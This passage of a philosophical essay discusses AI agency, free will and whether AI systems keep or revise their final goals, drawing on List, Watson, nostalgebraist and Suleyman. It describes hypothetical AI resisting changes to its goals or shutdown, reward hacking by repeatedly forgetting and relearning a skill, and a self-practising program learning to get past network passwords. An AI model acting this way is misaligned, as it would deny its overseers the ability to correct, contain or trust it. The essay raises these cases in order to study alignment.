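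MAGELLAN's program does not evaluate whether its goals are worth pursuing. A language model can at least write out that question and an answer, and Anthropic encourages its model Claude to do something like this. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* notes that Anthropic, in the document it calls Claude's constitution, invites Claude to think of its values as its own, even though Anthropic put them there. The post compares this with the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that a free agent acts on values it endorses on reflection.

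If training produced both a system's value and its endorsement of that value, the endorsement is very little evidence that the system chose the value. Researchers could train two models with opposite values and the same habit of reflecting on them. If each model always endorsed its original values, reflection would make no difference to which values it held. If both sometimes rejected a value that training had given them, and could explain why in terms of other things they cared about, a Kantian should find that more impressive.

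### Human desires also come from outside

The main reply to all these views is that human desires also come from outside. People like sugar because of natural selection, and they get many of their other desires from parents, schools and friends. If a goal from outside can't make something an agent, then people aren't agents either.

Enactivists can answer that they care about what is at stake for an agent, wherever its desires came from. A person inherits her hunger, but her own body will fail if she doesn't eat. This answer is consistent, but it requires them to give up the claim that a goal must be *self-set*. They would also need to say whether a robot that had to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts would count as an agent.

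Kantians can answer that people can revise the values they inherit. Somebody who grew up despising her neighbours' religion may come to think that this was wrong. But she relies on other values to do so, such as fairness, which also came from outside influences. Kantians can accept this if what matters is the process of revision, not whether its starting point was free of such influences. But then they have no reason in principle to exclude a machine that goes through the same process.

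Popa's defenders might say that evolution gave people desires without any purpose, and that most parents don't design their children, whereas engineers build AI systems to serve particular ends. Suppose two parents want a violinist in the family, so they choose an embryo with genes that make a love of music more likely. Their daughter grows up loving music, and her desire still seems to be hers even though it fits their plan. Perhaps she differs from an AI system because her parents can't control what she does with that desire, but that is a fact about her present abilities. In each case, the defence works only if it relies on what the system can do with a goal now, or what the system stands to lose, instead of where the goal came from.

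### List's middle view

Christian List's account of free will starts from present abilities. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
- It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

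None of these requires a system to have chosen its own goals. List points out that a judge who holds somebody responsible for a planned crime asks whether the defendant was, for instance, sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, not whether she controlled everything that formed her character, since nobody could pass that test.

Causal control requires that the person would not have acted without the mental state, and that she would have acted the same way with the same state in similar circumstances. For example, List raises his arm in a committee if he intends to vote yes, and wouldn't raise it without that intention. The exact state of his neurons matters much less to the explanation. After training, MAGELLAN's program seems to pass a version of this test, because changing its current goal from "pick up the water" to "grow a plant" changes what it does.

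List borrows Dennett's method of asking whether it helps to explain a system as an agent. But List treats the success of such an explanation as *evidence* that the system really is an agent, while Dennett sometimes treats it as all there is to being one. List also allows for degrees of free will, and MAGELLAN's program, with its narrow goals and few options, would have very little, if any. He doesn't say that any current AI system has free will, though he mentions the philosopher Frank Martela, who thinks that agents built on language models already do.

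*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* replies that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because meeting them gives a system only functional autonomy. Strong free will, on this view, also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of values. The paper holds that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment and gratitude, which P. F. Strawson thought were central to holding one another responsible, and that current AI systems have neither. It is sensible to ask whether a system can revise its goals, but much less clear why it would have to feel anything to do this, since noticing that two goals conflict and dropping one looks like a matter of reasoning.

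### Why would an AI system keep a fixed goal?

Arguments about advanced AI often assume that a system's final goal will never change. The blogger nostalgebraist questions this in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) In the picture nostalgebraist criticises, the system has many abilities that each serve a smaller goal, such as working out what people are thinking or finding simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A "wrapper" around these abilities holds one final goal and directs everything else. The abilities account for all of the system's success, but nothing they discover can change the final goal. Nostalgebraist asks why we should expect a system to have no internal process that could update it.

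A common answer, based on instrumental convergence, is that a system with a final goal will protect that goal. Suppose a system's only final goal is to save forests, and an engineer offers to make it care about rivers instead. The system judges the offer by its current goal. If it accepted, it would work on rivers and fewer forests would survive, so it refuses.

The argument is sound for a system that already has such a goal and understands what the change would do, but it doesn't explain how the system came to have a single fixed goal. One possible explanation is that training, competition or the system's own changes to itself might gradually make its goals more stable, because stable goals let a system have more effect on the world. A system that builds a dam one week and dismantles it the next will have less effect than one that keeps building.

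There are pressures in the other direction, however. Customers want one model that can help with both a tax return and a wedding speech, so companies have reason to train models that switch easily between given goals. A system might also have an instrumental reason to change a final goal. If others can inspect its goals before making a deal, a system that has a final goal of keeping promises may get better terms than one that would break them whenever doing so was to its advantage.

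One participant in the discussion of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* expects real learning systems to have a spread of possible goals that depends heavily on the situation and shifts as they encounter new situations. Nostalgebraist suggests that an AGI might be uncertain about morality, as people are, and open to persuasion through dialogue. The participant agrees about the uncertainty but doubts that a person could persuade a much cleverer system.

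Today's language models don't fit either picture very well. Their parameters normally stay the same while people use them, so the tendencies they learned in training are fixed until they are trained again. But what a model works towards changes with every prompt. The wrapper, if there is one, holds a goal something like "do what this conversation calls for". Whether that goal would stay stable in a system that could retrain itself is an open question, and the answer probably depends on how the system was built.

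### What changes for alignment

A system that chooses its own subgoals but not its final goal can do harm even when the final goal is acceptable, as in the Hugging Face attack. Developers therefore have to check the final goal and also limit how the system pursues it, for example by restricting what it can access.

A system that chooses what to practise by its learning progress could choose a dangerous skill, because that measure doesn't take danger into account. If such a program could practise on a company's computer network and was improving fastest at getting past passwords, it would keep returning to them. Developers who tested its abilities in March might have little idea of what it could do by June, so they would need to control which goals it could choose, record its choices and repeat their tests.

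They would also need to be careful about what they reward. Gaven and colleagues reward the acting copy of their model for reaching goals, not for making progress, so it gains nothing by manipulating the estimates. If they rewarded progress as MAGELLAN measures it, a drop in success rate from 40 to 10 percent would earn as much as a rise from 10 to 40. A program could then collect reward by repeatedly forgetting a skill and relearning it.

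A system with a fixed final goal may be predictable, but it has a reason to resist correction if that goal is wrong. Letting a system revise its final goals may make it easier to correct, but good test results would be a weaker guide to its later behaviour, and a persuasive user with bad intentions might be able to change its goals. Developers would therefore also have to test how the system revises its goals, including what it accepts as a reason to change them, whether it tells anyone, and whether people can reverse the change.

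Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants AI to remain subordinate to people and thinks companies shouldn't build systems that choose their own goals. In December 2025, The National (2025) quoted him describing AI that was already "designed inherently to self-improve, set its own goals". According to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026), he warned in September 2026 that an AI system able to set its own goals, earn its own money and own its own assets would amount to a new species, which might not act in humanity's interests.

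Suleyman doesn't think AI systems have desires. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay in which he writes that they "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He criticises Anthropic for training Claude to believe it may be conscious, and warns that a system which thinks its rights are under attack could become impossible to control. He isn't a neutral critic, because Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and a customer that wants to stop paying for its models. The computer scientist Wendy Hall welcomed the debate but objected to alarmist language from the industry.

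His prediction about Claude doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious, and researchers could test it. They could train two copies of a model, one with the passages about consciousness and moral status and one without, and compare how often each resists being shut down or retrained.

Suleyman's broader warning needs a more precise definition of setting goals. MAGELLAN's program chooses its own practice goals and is harmless, while an agent with money could do a great deal of damage pursuing a badly chosen goal that someone gave it. An agent's resources may matter more than the origin of its goal. Suleyman disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about resources, since their A-corps would deliberately put AI systems in control of money.
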